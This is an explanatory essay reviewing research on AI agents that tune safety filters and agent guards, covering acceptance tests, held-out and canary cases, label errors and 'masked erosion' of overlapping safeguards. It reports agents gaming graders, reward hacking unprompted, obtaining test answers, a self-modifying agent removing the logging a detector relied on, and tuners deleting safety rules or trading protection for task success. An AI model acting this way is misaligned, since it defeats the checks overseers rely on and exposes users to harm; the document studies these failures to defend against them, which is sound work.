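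Over 1,024 tasks, unsafe outcomes fell from 28% with the unedited files to 18% with the edited ones, and the share of tasks completed rose from 44% to 75%. Periodically retraining the guard's own model cut unsafe outcomes further, to 14%. The gains depended heavily on the kind of task. Unsafe outcomes fell from 20% to zero on 200 unseen tasks with deliberate attacks, but rose from 17% to 23% on 100 unseen tasks from a benchmark of more general safety failures. That rise amounts to six tasks and could be chance, but even a version whose guard had trained on twice as much experience only got back to 17%.

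*HARDE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) restricts its agent more tightly. It divides the guard into a trigger, which selects the actions to inspect, a monitor, which judges them, and a feedback module, which determines what happens after a warning. The agent may rewrite only one of these parts per round, and software rejects any wider edit. The agent also cannot see the held-out cases. After up to ten rounds, the system keeps the version with the highest "safe success", the share of tasks completed without the attack succeeding.

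This restriction seems to have helped. On SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which a long task conceals a harmful side task, an agent that could rewrite everything at once scored 0.27 on safe success. Limiting it to one module a round raised the score to 0.37, and adding a written guide based on earlier trials raised it to 0.50. The unrestricted agent often did about as well as the restricted one on the examples used for tuning, so it probably fitted its edits too closely to them.

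HARDE also shows that a tuning agent can reduce over-blocking. The guard was tested on AgentDyn, a benchmark of attacks hidden in web pages and other tool results. With a small monitor model, Qwen3-8B, the unedited guard stopped every attack in the benchmark but let the main agent finish only 14% of its tasks. After tuning, the guard still stopped every attack, and the main agent finished 95% of its tasks.

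*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds a formal check. A language model drafts rules about structured facts, such as whether a payment recipient came from the user or from an untrusted web page. A program called a solver then searches for any combination of those facts in which the rules would violate a fixed safety requirement. If it finds one, the model has to revise the rules. The model's instructions also allow it to use evidence from attacks only to remove permissions, and to add permissions only on the basis of trusted, harmless tasks.

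The main version of ActGov belongs partly to the second view because administrators confirm the rules before use. With that review, and with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the main agent, successful attacks on AgentDyn fell from 8.6% to 0.7%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 77% to 60%. Without human review, successful attacks stayed at or below 0.7%, but completion dropped to between 28% and 53%, depending on which model wrote the rules. The unreviewed runs also had fewer rounds and less data, so the lack of review doesn't explain the whole difference. Rules written for one benchmark and applied to the other blocked every attack, but also most of the legitimate work.

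| System | What the agent may edit | What it cannot change | Check before an edit takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCoEvo | Five kinds of file | Evaluator, main model, code | Format only |
| HARDE | One module per round | Main model, monitor model, held-out cases | Score on the tuning examples |
| ActGov | Authorisation rules | Fixed safety requirements | Solver, then administrators in the main version |

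These results apply only partly to content filters. Software can usually check whether an agent sent money to the wrong account, and the benchmarks provide that kind of feedback after every task. A content filter gets no such feedback on the harmful text it lets through. ActGov's solver also needs facts with a fixed list of possible values, and a payment is much easier to describe that way than a sarcastic remark. The restrictions on what the agent may edit are easier to carry over, because a company can impose them on any kind of file.

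### A better score from a weaker guard

Critics of unattended tuning can accept all of these gains and still object that a rising score doesn't show that a filter has become safer. In HARDE's SHADE-Arena results with the small monitor model, for example, the unedited guard stopped 94% of attacks but let the main agent finish only 29% of its tasks. The tuned guard raised completion to 50% and achieved the best safe success of any method tested, but it stopped only 57% of attacks. SHADE-Arena has just 17 cases, so the exact figures are shaky, but the tuning agent gave up protection for task completion, and the score rewarded that trade.

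Limits on the size of an edit offer less protection than they seem to. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that even minor changes to a policy's wording or presentation can alter decisions about content that hasn't changed. Speed also adds risk, because an agent that can release a good fix within an hour can release a bad one just as fast and then base its next edit on it.

A defender of the first view would reply that these are faults in the acceptance test, and that people can write a better one. The test could reject any edit that reduces the share of harmful content caught, even if it removes many false positives, instead of using a combined score. That rule would have rejected the tuned guard in the SHADE-Arena example. It would also reject many sensible edits, so a company would probably allow small drops in detection for mild harms and none for grave ones.

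Another possibility is ActGov's one-way limit, under which a tuning agent could only tighten a content filter. But the agent then couldn't fix false positives, which is often the reason for having a tuning agent. A closer equivalent would let the agent loosen a rule only when the change is supported by examples that trusted people had labelled harmless.

The filter's design can also help. *Case as Judge* proposes a filter that stores past cases with their labels and classifies a new item by a vote among the most similar cases. To change the policy, someone relabels stored cases, so an edit should affect only content that resembles them, which would make an agent's changes easier to trace. All of these replies still depend on the test set containing the kind of harm that a bad edit would let through.

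### The case for a person's approval

Musubi's optimizer already works as the second view recommends, and ROOST's template leans the same way.

Accountability is one reason to require a person's approval. A company that filters what people can read or ask has a power over them that normally comes with explanations and appeals. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) draws on Suzor's argument that platforms act as private regulators, often in place of formal legal mechanisms. It adds that automated enforcement oversimplifies complex social and political issues, that moderation affects marginalised users disproportionately, and that users have few ways to challenge a decision. An agent that writes and releases its own rules could make this worse, since a blocked user might find that nobody at the company had decided on the rule. Requiring approval makes someone responsible for understanding and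 defending each rule.

The other argument is that deciding what counts as harm is a choice of values, which no test score can settle. A labelled test set records the decisions of whoever labelled it. A filter can achieve an F1 of 0.95 by agreeing with most of those decisions, even if the labels are prejudiced or outdated.

One human-written advertising rule that Wu and colleagues give as an example bans pictures of well-known people who died in the last six months. Deep Policy Research found a related rule about exploiting dead celebrities for profit, but no amount of searching would show that the period should be six months rather than two years, so somebody has to choose it.

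An agent can also adopt values that nobody at the company chose. Deep Policy Research took a rule from a website on cultural differences, which said that messages related to violence may include innocent-looking idioms that desensitise people to violence. The website gave "bite the bullet" as one example. A filter that applied this rule strictly would flag a lot of ordinary speech.

*What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) argues that central moderation on platforms assumes one boundary for harm can apply to everybody, although people experience harm differently. Fixed categories are easier to enforce consistently, but they suppress too little for some people and too much for others. Gajewska (2026), in *Who Decides What Is Harmful?*, likewise objects that top-down rules often fail to allow for how subjective harm is.

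The boundary also moves for political reasons. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* mentions that Meta and X have reduced enforcement in the name of free speech. These were decisions about what to permit, and an agent could not have derived them from an error rate.

### Whose values, and can the approver see them?

These scholars only partly support the second view, because neither paper asks for an employee to approve the rules. Gajewska proposes using more AI, with a group of agents that model each user's sensitivities and filter accordingly. This improved accuracy by up to 32% over filters that treat everyone alike. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* also argues for giving users more control. By their reasoning, an employee who approves an agent's rule still imposes the same boundary on everyone.

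That objection is serious where the main harm is offence to the reader, and much weaker for weapons. A user's tolerance is a good guide to which insults they should see, but it has no bearing on whether they should receive instructions that could kill other people. A company has to set that limit for everyone, and an accountable person seems a better choice than an agent to set it.

A more practical objection is that the approver may be unable to recognise a good rule. Wu and colleagues asked three senior content reviewers to rate the agent's advertising rules from 0 to 2. The rules on financial claims got the highest average of the four groups for usefulness inside the company (1.69), and the rules on misleading advertisements got the lowest (0.97). But when the filter used the rules, the financial ones performed furthest below the experts' version, while the misleading-advertisement ones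 came very close to it. The reviewers also agreed about the financial rules no more than chance would predict.

They were judging rules one at a time, and a list of sensible rules can still leave out the ones that matter. Anyone who had to approve an agent's edit by reading it would have the same problem. Supporters of approval can answer that the reviewer should look at which decisions the edit changes instead of how it is worded, as Pinterest's team does. A reviewer who sees 40 posts that the new rule would allow and the old one would not can decide whether those posts should be allowed.

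Supporters of unattended changes also answer the argument from values, saying that people could make the value judgements once, in the labels and the acceptance test, and leave the agent to work within them. Researchers already do something like this. Abdulkadir's search program used a score weighted 40% on malware requests, 40% on jailbreaks, 10% on errors on harmless requests and 10% on speed. He picked those weights by hand, and he acknowledges that a real product would require reasoning about the goals separately. When SafeCoEvo retrains its guard, it penalises a missed danger more heavily than a needless warning.

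This works for the cases that people foresaw, but a tuning agent spends much of its time on cases they didn't, where the existing labels and weights give no clear answer. A compromise between the two views might let the agent change wording freely as long as no decision on an agreed set of examples changes, and require a person to approve any edit that changes one.

### Rules beyond the agent's reach

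Liu and Long (2026) conclude in *Masked Erosion* that self-improving agents should keep "safety-critical behaviour outside the optimizer". In experiments on rules that stop AI agents from misusing credentials or deleting live data, they found that a test can miss the loss of one safeguard when another safeguard still blocks the same harm.

For content filters, the third view is most persuasive for harms so grave that even one more miss may be too many. Such harms are also rare, so a test set is unlikely to contain enough realistic examples to reveal a small increase in misses. If nobody can measure an edit's effect well enough, it makes sense not to let the agent make that edit.

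The same reasoning applies to the tools that measure the agent's work. So and colleagues cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own software, which removed the logging that its hallucination detector relied on. An agent with write access to the test set, the acceptance test or the audit trail could disable a check without changing any safety rule. SafeCoEvo and HARDE already keep the evaluator out of the agent's reach, so even researchers who favour self-revising guards accept part of the third view. The disagreement is over whether the agent should also be barred from changing the most serious safety rules.

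One objection to the third view is that if companies lock the rules for their most sensitive subjects against the agent, those rules may go longest without repair. Claude Fable 5's biology filter, which guarded against exactly the kind of harm that the third view would put off limits to the agent, was notorious for over-blocking. People could still revise the locked rules, as Anthropic revised the biology filter. Under the third view, biologists and ordinary users would wait longer for corrections, but a disastrous correction would be less likely.

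It is harder to answer the technical objection that protecting a rule's text does not protect its effect. In one of So and colleagues' runs with locked safety text, the agent added a tip elsewhere that discouraged extra account checks. Content policies have the same weakness, because language models read a policy as a whole. An agent could leave the section on weapons untouched and still weaken it by adding a broad exception for education or by moving another category ahead of it. A company could reduce this risk by putting the protected rules in a separate filter, with its own model and policy text, that can block content even when the tuned filter allows it. The company would then have to run a second check on every output, and the agent couldn't correct the protected filter's false positives.

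### An agent that tunes the filter over its own model family

A company that builds language models will be tempted to use its own model as the tuning agent. One version of the model would loosen or tighten the filter that screens another version's output. Firms don't usually let people audit their own departments, and the same objection seems to apply here.

This can be a problem even if the model has nothing like loyalty, because two models with similar training are likely to have similar blind spots. If the main model produces a dangerous answer because it doesn't recognise the danger, the agent tuning the filter may miss the danger too, record the block as a false positive and write an exception for it. The company may also favour loosening the filter, since wrongful blocks annoy paying customers.

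Abdulkadir's study shows a simple form of the problem. He used one classifier both to filter answers and to count the harmful ones that remained, and he warns that the filter and the measurements would share any blind spot. In one setting, the filter replaced every answer that scored 0.5 or higher for harm with a stock refusal, yet the classifier still counted 88–90% of jailbreak attempts as successful. The classifier reads the request and the answer together, so it was probably reacting to the request and marking refusals as harmful. A program that tuned the filter to that number would be responding to a measurement error. A separate judge, or a person reading a few of the answers, would probably have noticed the error.

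ActGov's unreviewed runs come closer to the case of a model writing rules for its own family. Three models each wrote rules for a main agent running on DeepSeek-v4-pro. The rules that DeepSeek-v4-pro wrote were the most permissive, letting the main agent finish 53% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 32% and 28% under the other models' rules. Attacks succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases under all three sets of rules, so the extra freedom did no visible harm. DeepSeek-v4-pro may be more permissive with its own family, or it may be better at writing rules. Zhang and colleagues did not try its rules on a different main agent, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

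However, a model from the same family as the model being screened may be unusually good at spotting how that model phrases evasive or half-hidden answers. That is a reason to let it search for errors and suggest fixes, but a poor reason to let it decide which blocks were mistakes or approve its own edits.

### The facts that would decide it

Evidence cannot settle all of this disagreement, because people differ on how bad a missed harm is compared with a wrongly blocked question. Much of it, however, depends on facts that researchers can investigate.

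The first view depends on tests that catch bad edits, including those that improve the filter's average performance but let through a rare kind of harm. If tests miss such edits, an agent could stay within its limits, pass every check and still make the filter worse. Better tests would also weaken the case for barring the agent from changing some rules, which is based partly on harms too rare to measure.

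A company might have a second AI check the tuning agent's edits, as Musubi is trying to do. This would give the company a fast reviewer and spare people from reading disturbing material, but it helps only if the second model makes different mistakes from the first. If the two models share their errors, their agreement is little evidence that an edit is sound, and the conflict of interest remains.

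The second view depends on whether approvers reject an agent's bad edits, which would justify some delay. If they accept nearly everything, their approval is recorded but protects nobody, and it may make the company more confident than it should be.

How much freedom a company can safely give an agent depends on how soon the company would notice the damage from a bad edit and whether it could undo that damage. The company can restore an old policy text in seconds, and for insults or spam, catching the bad edit quickly and reversing it may be enough. But if the filter has let through instructions for a weapon, restoring the old rule does nothing about the copies people have already saved.

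## How wrong labels and weak tests become wrong rules

An agent that may change a filter whenever its edits pass a test is only as safe as the test. If the test is faulty, a company that runs it once gets one wrong number, but an agent that reruns it after every edit gradually builds the test's errors into the filter's rules, because edits that match those errors score better than edits that don't.

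The fullest account of such failures comes from outside content moderation. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running agents that rewrite prompts, the written instructions that a language model follows. Nine of the agents' ten sets of test cases covered legal and commercial document review, such as checking contract clauses against a compliance policy, and the tenth covered code quality. A contract-review prompt resembles a filter's policy text, since in both cases a model judges a passage against written rules.

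The evidence has other limits. Wahi is the only author, and outsiders can't rerun the work because the systems are internal. Each set had between 9 and 100 cases, all the agents and graders belonged to one model family, and most figures come from a single run. These limits make the report poor evidence of how often these failures happen, though it is still good evidence that they do happen.

### A wrong label deletes a correct rule

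Human reviewers recorded whether a clause broke the rules, marked the offending text and gave their reasons. A program then converted these records into the contract labels by looking for a particular piece of text in each record. If that text was missing, the program labelled the clause compliant, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction required, but the program labelled it compliant.

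The agent that reviewed contracts correctly flagged the missing tax clauses, but the grader followed the incorrect label and counted this as a false positive. A second agent, the optimizer, was meant to fix errors, so it deleted the tax-compliance rules from the prompt. With the new prompt, the reviewing agent matched the labels more closely but was worse at reviewing contracts.

This invented example shows how the same thing could happen to a content filter. A company's reviewers mark 15 chatbot answers as harmful because they help fraudsters pose as a bank. A faulty import puts all 15 in a test set of 500 but labels 12 of them harmless. The filter blocks all 15, so the test reports 12 false positives, each caused by the policy's clause on impersonating banks. The tuning agent deletes the clause. The filter's results now match the 12 wrong labels but not the three right ones, so its accuracy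 on the test rises by 1.8 percentage points, while outside the test it lets through answers that help with this kind of fraud.

An acceptance test that forbade any drop in the harmful content caught would reject the deletion, because three of the 15 labels are correct. If the import had mislabeled all 15, even that test would accept the deletion. A held-out set would not help if its labels came from the same import, because the deletion would raise the score there too.

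### How often the labels are wrong

Label errors are common in the public data that developers use to test safety filters. Astroware, which makes an open filter for user requests, reviewed 1,420 apparent failures by its filter on English benchmarks. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that 731 of them (51.5%) were labelling mistakes. The label was wrong in 77% of the cases where the filter had apparently missed a harmful request, but in only 3% of those where it had apparently flagged a harmless one. One request labelled harmful was "Tell me a joke about men", and a tuning agent that tried to fix that supposed miss would write a rule against harmless jokes.

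Astroware judged its own filter against its own policy and reviewed only the cases where the filter and the label disagreed. The review missed cases where both were wrong, so it could only improve the filter's score.

Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), in *CourtGuard*, found errors in the opposite direction. Where their safety checker disagreed with the human labels in public datasets such as JailJudge and HarmBench, they found multiple cases in which the checker had correctly flagged content the labellers missed. In their examples, the labellers had marked harmful answers as safe. An agent that tuned a filter to labels like those would loosen it.

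Even a few wrong labels can mislead a tuning agent, because it studies the cases where the filter and the label disagree. Suppose 20 labels in a test set of 1,000 are wrong and the filter makes 40 real mistakes. The agent sees about 60 errors, a third of which come from wrong labels. Once it has cut the real mistakes to 10, wrong labels account for two-thirds of the remaining errors, and the agent can raise the score much further only by making the filter match them. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found a similar pattern in image recognition, where between about a third and a half of the errors made by the five most accurate models were on images with wrong or questionable labels.

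Companies can check labels before an agent uses them. The system in *Case as Judge* admits a batch of past decisions to its library only when moderators who review a sample agree with at least 95% of the labels. But a batch can pass this check even if most labels in one category are wrong. The 12 bad labels in the bank example make up only 2.4% of the test set.

Fresh human judgements offer better protection, because they don't depend on the old labels. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* describes a Pinterest system that sends a random sample of each day's items to people to check. A daily sample would eventually expose a common kind of fraud that the filter had started to allow, but it would probably miss a rare one.

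### A broken prompt wins

An early version of Wahi's system tuned the prompt for a model that rated code from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness. The optimizer replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder, and the model then returned prose with no ratings. The program that read its answers should have reported a failure, but it recorded a 3 for every quality. Those 3s were closer to the human scores than the scattered 4s and 5s the original prompt had produced, so the average error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92 and the system chose the prompt without a rubric.

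Software around a safety filter also needs a default for answers it can't read. If the default is to allow the content, an edit that garbles the filter's answers will remove every false positive, which will look like a perfect result to an agent told to reduce them. If the default is to block the content, the same edit will achieve perfect recall by blocking everything. A company can prevent both outcomes by measuring false positives and false negatives separately and counting every unreadable answer as a failure.

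### A better score with no better judgement

In the compliance tests, a language model graded the agent's explanation of each problem by comparing it with the human reviewer's. The grader gave a lot of weight to certain stock terms. The optimizer found this pattern without any hint and rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a set passage full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding faulty clauses.

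Some products, such as Musubi's PolicyAI, return their reasoning along with a label. If a company scores the reasoning too, tuning could make it sound better than it is. A filter that returns only "block" or "allow" avoids this risk because it gives no explanation.

An optimizer can also fit its rules to the examples in the test set. When Wahi tuned the code grader on 15 repositories, the grader's ratings matched the reference scores exactly 80% of the time, but on the full set of 54 they matched 51.9% of the time. If the 15 were part of the 54, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%. The labels may explain some of this gap, because senior engineers scored only 15 of the repositories and a model calibrated to their scores labelled the rest.

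To spot an overfitted rule, Wahi asks whether it would still be correct if someone replaced every test case. A limit on contract length passes if it comes from a professional standard, but fails if the optimizer chose it because three failing contracts happened to exceed it. The wording may be identical in both cases, so a reviewer can tell them apart only if the agent records where each rule came from.

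Tuning doesn't always overfit. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which covers a guard for AI agents, reports that refining the guard's list of permitted requests raised accuracy on unseen messages from 92.4% to 96.0%. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an agent noticed overfitting in its own work and chose a prompt it had not yet validated. That prompt scored 52.0% on a final test, against 49.3% for the prompt with the best validation score. But the difference was only four of the test's 150 examples, so it could be chance.

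Agents also sometimes game an evaluation outright. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models and found that they did this unprompted in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks and 2.9% of runs on narrow ones. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that current agents are not good enough at locating such gaming.

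### PROCTOR's separation of roles

Wahi first tried to fix the code grader by rewriting its rubric. After four rounds of tighter definitions and extra checks, exact agreement with the reference scores fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. Making the grader write its reasons before its score then raised agreement to 51.9%. This is only three more exact matches than at the start, out of 54 repositories, so the finding needs repeating.

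The larger remedy was a system called PROCTOR, which prevents any one agent from both proposing a change and applying it. The Critic diagnoses why cases failed but may not draft new wording. The Optimizer uses that diagnosis to draft a small edit. The Teacher, also a language model, grades the draft on criteria such as clarity and whether it states a general rule. Only the Orchestrator can run tests or change the prompt. The other agents have no tools and see only what the Orchestrator sends them.

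Ordinary code checks each draft before the Teacher reads it. The code rejects a draft that adds more than one example or makes more than two edits to the instructions, or more than five if the Critic has called for restructuring. It also rejects drafts that tell the model to use tools, change the required form of the answer or make the prompt unreadable. The Teacher cannot overrule a rejection. Wahi argues that a language model's verdict should be only advice and that fixed checks should decide.

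The acceptance rule has two steps. Let S be the current prompt and p the proposed edit. The Orchestrator applies the edit only if

M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1,

where M(p) is 1 if the edit passes every mechanical check and T(p) is 1 if the Teacher approves it. The Orchestrator then reruns the tests and keeps the edit only if

R(S with p) ≥ R(S),

where R is the share of training cases (the cases the agents may see) that the prompt passes. If R falls, the Critic studies the newly failed cases and the Optimizer tries to repair the edit. After three unsuccessful attempts, the Orchestrator restores the old prompt.

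This rule compares totals, so it would keep a filter edit that removed five false positives and added five missed harms. The rule could also have kept the deletion of the tax rules if the Teacher had approved it, because R measures agreement with the labels even when they are wrong.

*AskALCF* (2026), which describes an assistant for users of a supercomputing centre, has a stricter rule. An edit must improve the cases it was meant to fix and leave a set of control cases stable, both measured against a frozen set of expert judgements. A company could apply this rule to a filter, using the gravest harms as the control cases. *AskALCF* also warns that a language model's output varies from run to run, so a small gain may disappear when someone repeats the test.

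### Hidden cases and impossible cases

PROCTOR holds out about a fifth of the cases in its larger test sets. The agents that diagnose, draft and grade never see these cases, and the Orchestrator sees only their overall pass rate. If the training score rises and the held-out score doesn't, PROCTOR records a warning but does not reject the edit.

On the largest test set, tuning raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi regards this as real evidence that the improvement carried over to new cases. But 10.5 points is two cases out of 19, and rerunning an unchanged test often moved the result by one case. The other held-out sets had only four to eight cases, and test sets with fewer than 20 cases had no held-out set.

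PROCTOR also uses canary cases, which an agent can't pass without cheating. The idea came from a mistake in a contract case, whose recorded answer treated a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No sensible review would produce that answer, so an agent that gives it has probably obtained the answers without doing the review. In early runs, agents that had done this scored 100% on the 47 contract cases, while the same prompt scored 68.1% under clean conditions. PROCTOR now treats a perfect score as a reason for an audit.

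A canary is harder to build for a filter that only blocks or allows, because such a filter can match an absurd label by mistake. A company would need several canaries, perhaps ten ordinary recipes labelled as weapons instructions, and would have to keep them out of the training cases. If the filter blocks all ten but allows other recipes, the labels have probably leaked.

### What the 13 rejections show

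Over about 50 rounds of tuning, Wahi logged 13 rejections or reversals.

| What PROCTOR stopped | Number | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that lowered the pass rate | 6 | The Teacher had approved all six |
| Edits telling the model to use tools | 3 | The mechanical check caught them |
| Edits with too many examples | 2 | The Optimizer's instructions allowed more examples than the check did |
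| A prompt with its rubric removed | 1 | Elsewhere, Wahi credits a human audit |
| An impossible case that an agent passed | 1 | The agent had obtained the recorded answer |

The six reversals are the most useful result, and rerunning the tests caught all of them. In one, the pass rate fell from 88.9% to 33.3% after an edit that the Teacher had approved. The Teacher reads the wording of an edit but cannot see what effect it will have, and it may also favour text written by its own kind of model.

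The rejected placeholder prompt is weaker evidence for the automatic checks. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught it, yet the log lists it as an automatic rejection. More importantly, a log of rejections cannot include a bad edit that raised the score, such as the deletion of the tax rules. The log shows that the checks stopped some bad edits, but not how many they missed.

### Freezing the policy before the final test

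A tuning agent can overfit to a test set that it uses repeatedly, even without seeing the individual answers. In *PolicyGuard*, Park, Kim and Shim (2026) avoided this by freezing their policy before a single final test. Their filter screens prompts to AI coding assistants for passwords, personal data, confidential business information and attempts to manipulate the filter. Like CoPE, it reads its rules from a plain-language policy. People edited that policy, so the study tested the evaluation method but not a tuning agent.

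The team generated 2,000 synthetic prompts and split them into four groups. They kept prompts made from the same template in the same group, so that no near-copy of a known example could appear in the final test. They wrote the policy using 421 prompts and used another 435 to find and correct its errors. They planned to stop when two rounds in a row each improved the blocking rate by less than 1%. They then froze the policy, the test code and the planned statistics, and recorded the policy's hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. They tested the frozen policy once on the remaining two groups.

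| Final test | Prompts | Accuracy | Missed sensitive prompts | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden holdout | 217 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Frozen test | 927 | 96.8% | 13 | 17 |

The 217 prompts on which the filter scored perfectly were probably easier than those in the larger test. If the two groups had been equally difficult, a filter with the larger test's error rate would have had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a perfect score on the smaller group. Park and colleagues call that score strong evidence against overfitting, but the larger test is the better guide. Seven of its 17 false positives were questions that asked about procedures, such as how to replace access keys, and contained no secrets.

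All the prompts were synthetic, and nobody attacked the filter. Even so, a company could apply this protocol directly to a content filter. The tuning agent would edit the filter freely using one set of examples, and a separate team would keep the final test and run it once before release.

A sealed test works properly only once. If the agent revises the policy in response to the result, the test examples become part of its training material. An agent that edits every day would therefore need a steady supply of newly labelled examples, and labelling them takes some of the human time that the agent was supposed to save.

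The final test also needs enough harmful examples. Suppose an edit makes a filter miss one in 20 of the harmful outputs it used to catch. A test with 20 such outputs has a 36% chance of showing no loss. If the edit makes the filter miss only one in 200, even a test with 600 such outputs has about a 5% chance of showing no loss. Collecting 600 realistic examples is feasible for insults but very hard for biological weapons.

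### Evidence closer to content filters

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sangfor, a Chinese security company, already lets agents retrain a live content filter. Once staff confirm that the filter is missing a new kind of threat, agents generate about 4,000 training examples, check their labels, retrain the filter and test it. Before release, the new version must meet a numerical standard that includes a limit on how much worse it may perform on held-out examples of earlier threats. An update takes 16 to 24 hours and requires about two hours of human work. In the two months after April 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without a person taking over.

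This is the strongest evidence here that automated tests can support frequent updates to a content filter. The agents also make the harmless examples difficult. For a new category such as help with gambling, every harmless example is also about gambling, so the filter cannot succeed by blocking the whole topic. But these agents change training data, so their results may not carry over to editing policy text. AI models also write the examples and check the labels, so if they misunderstand a threat, the mistake could enter the training data unnoticed.

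*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the effect of wrong feedback, though on a guard that screens agents' actions rather than content. A language model proposes formal rules, and a program rejects any set in which two rules give opposite answers to the same case. A new rule takes effect only after enough evidence supports it, and it stops applying if later feedback contradicts it. One wrong label should therefore not be enough to change a decision. The guard still outperformed its rivals when the researchers corrupted some of the feedback, although the main comparison covers only actions to which an active rule applied.

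Waiting for more evidence works best when mistakes are scattered. In the tax example, the faulty program would have kept producing the same wrong label, and each repeat would have looked like more evidence for deleting the rule.

### An experiment that would settle more of the question

Researchers have already built content filters in which a model revises the policy based on the filter's errors. In *SafeVision* (2025), GPT-4o reviews misclassified images and updates the written policy when the images belong to a category the policy doesn't cover. Evidence is still missing on how many bad edits would pass a good acceptance test.

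To measure this, researchers could have experts carefully check several thousand examples, then make copies with deliberate label errors. One copy might have errors scattered at random, while another might have most of the labels wrong in one category of harm. A tuning agent would use each copy to revise the same filter under several acceptance tests, such as a combined score, a rule that the filter must catch at least as much harmful content as before, and PROCTOR's full set of checks. For each kind of harm, the researchers would then count the accepted edits that made the filter worse on a separate set of correctly labelled examples hidden from the agent.

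If almost no bad edits got through, even when most labels in one category were wrong, the case for letting an agent work unattended on that kind of harm would be much stronger. If many did, a company would need a check that doesn't rely on the same labels, such as a person reviewing the decisions an edit changes. The experiment would be least informative about the gravest harms, because realistic examples of them are scarce.

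## Whether tests notice that a safeguard has been lost

A bad deletion can pass an acceptance test even when every label is correct. Suppose a filter's policy has two rules against bank fraud. Rule A blocks messages that pose as a bank, and rule B blocks messages that ask for a password. The test set contains 100 fraudulent messages, such as "This is your bank, please confirm your password", that break both rules. A tuning agent finds that rule A also blocks 30 harmless items, such as short stories about bank clerks, and deletes it. Rule B still blocks all 100 fraudulent messages, so the test results show 30 fewer false positives and no new missed harms.

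Deleting rule A would pass even an acceptance test that forbids any drop in harmful content caught, and would also pass on a held-out set of similar messages. But the filter would then rely on rule B alone. If someone later adds an exception to rule B for ordinary password-reset emails, the filter may let through fraud that rule A would have blocked.

So and colleagues call such a deletion "masked", because another safeguard hides its effect, and they call the gradual loss of overlapping safeguards masked erosion. They measure the loss as a fall in margin. Let S be the safeguards in place and h(T) the rate of harm when only the safeguards in T remain. A set counts as protected if its harm rate is at most 5%. The margin is then

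m(S) = min{ |S \ T| : T ⊆ S and h(T) > 0.05 },

or the smallest number of safeguards whose removal would push harm above 5%. On the bank messages, the filter had a margin of 2 before the deletion and 1 after it. The test would have revealed the loss only if it had included fraud that rule A alone blocks, such as a message that poses as a bank and asks the reader to ring a number.

### Planted deletions in two simulations

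A study by So and colleagues looked at agents that use software tools to carry out tasks, rather than at content filters. Each agent follows written instructions, and an improvement loop repeatedly proposes a change to those instructions and keeps it if it meets an acceptance rule.

The first simulation, AppWorld, contains imitations of apps such as Gmail and Venmo. The agent has notes with login details, and in some tasks a note holds another user's working login, which the task never requires. Harm means using that login for anything beyond signing in, or changing the other user's account. One of the four safeguards labels each note with its owner. The others tell the agent to compare a noted login with the requester's own before using it, tell it to check the account after signing in, and forbid it to use anyone else's login.

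In the second simulation, OpsSim, the agent clears old entries from a computer system, and the notes in some tasks suggest a shortcut that would also delete an entry still in use. Under the safeguards, the agent should stay within the request, ask the owner before deleting, use administrator rights only when necessary, and do a trial run before any bulk deletion. Fixed code detects harm in both simulations, so the results don't depend on an AI judge.

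The team measured harm under all 16 combinations of the four safeguards in each simulation, then ran 411 loops under ten acceptance rules. In 393 of the loops, a program proposed deleting one randomly chosen safeguard at each step, usually for eight steps. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the instructions freely. The acceptance rule usually compared the old and new versions on 40 tasks, about four of which contained a trap.

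In AppWorld, the main model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never misused a login with all four safeguards in place, but did so in 69% of trap tasks with none. The owner labels and the login comparison were each sufficient alone, so the agent started with a margin of 2, meaning it had to lose both to become unprotected. Deletions masked by a remaining safeguard caused new harm in only about 1.6% of trap tasks, compared with 42% for deletions that left the agent unprotected. At the 1.6% rate, a test with four trap tasks would have about a 6% chance (1 − 0.984⁴) of revealing new harm.

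### Deletions that pass by chance

The simplest acceptance rule keeps any version that solves more tasks than the old one. Under this rule, five of six AppWorld loops with DeepSeek ended unprotected, four of them with no safeguards left. The rule accepted 48% of the proposed deletions. Most of these acceptances were noise, since the same rule would have accepted 36% of edits that changed nothing. The agents lost their safeguards for no lasting gain, since the final versions solved 36% of new tasks, compared with 40% for the original.

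A significance test left none of the six loops unprotected and accepted only 4% of deletions. It counts only the tasks on which the old and new versions get different results, and accepts the new version if chance would produce that many wins at most 5% of the time. Five wins and no losses are enough, because a fair coin lands heads five times in a row 3% of the time, but four wins are too few, because four heads in a row come up 6% of the time. The test also tended to reject small real improvements. It accepted an edit that raised success by 7.5 percentage points only 8% of the time, whereas the simple rule accepted it 96% of the time. An edit that raised success by 27.5 points passed the test 91% of the time.

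A company could apply the same test to a content filter by counting the examples that only one version classifies correctly. That would stop a tuning agent from deleting rules because of random fluctuations. It would not prevent the agent from deleting rule A in the bank example, because the 30 fewer false positives are a real improvement.

### Deletions that bring a real gain

The significance test failed to prevent the loss of safeguards in OpsSim when they used up steps that the agent needed for its task. With a limit of three steps, DeepSeek completed 30% of harmless tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. Seven of 12 loops ended unprotected under the significance test, compared with 11 of 12 under the simple rule. The test correctly detected that the deletions raised task success, but it measured only task success.

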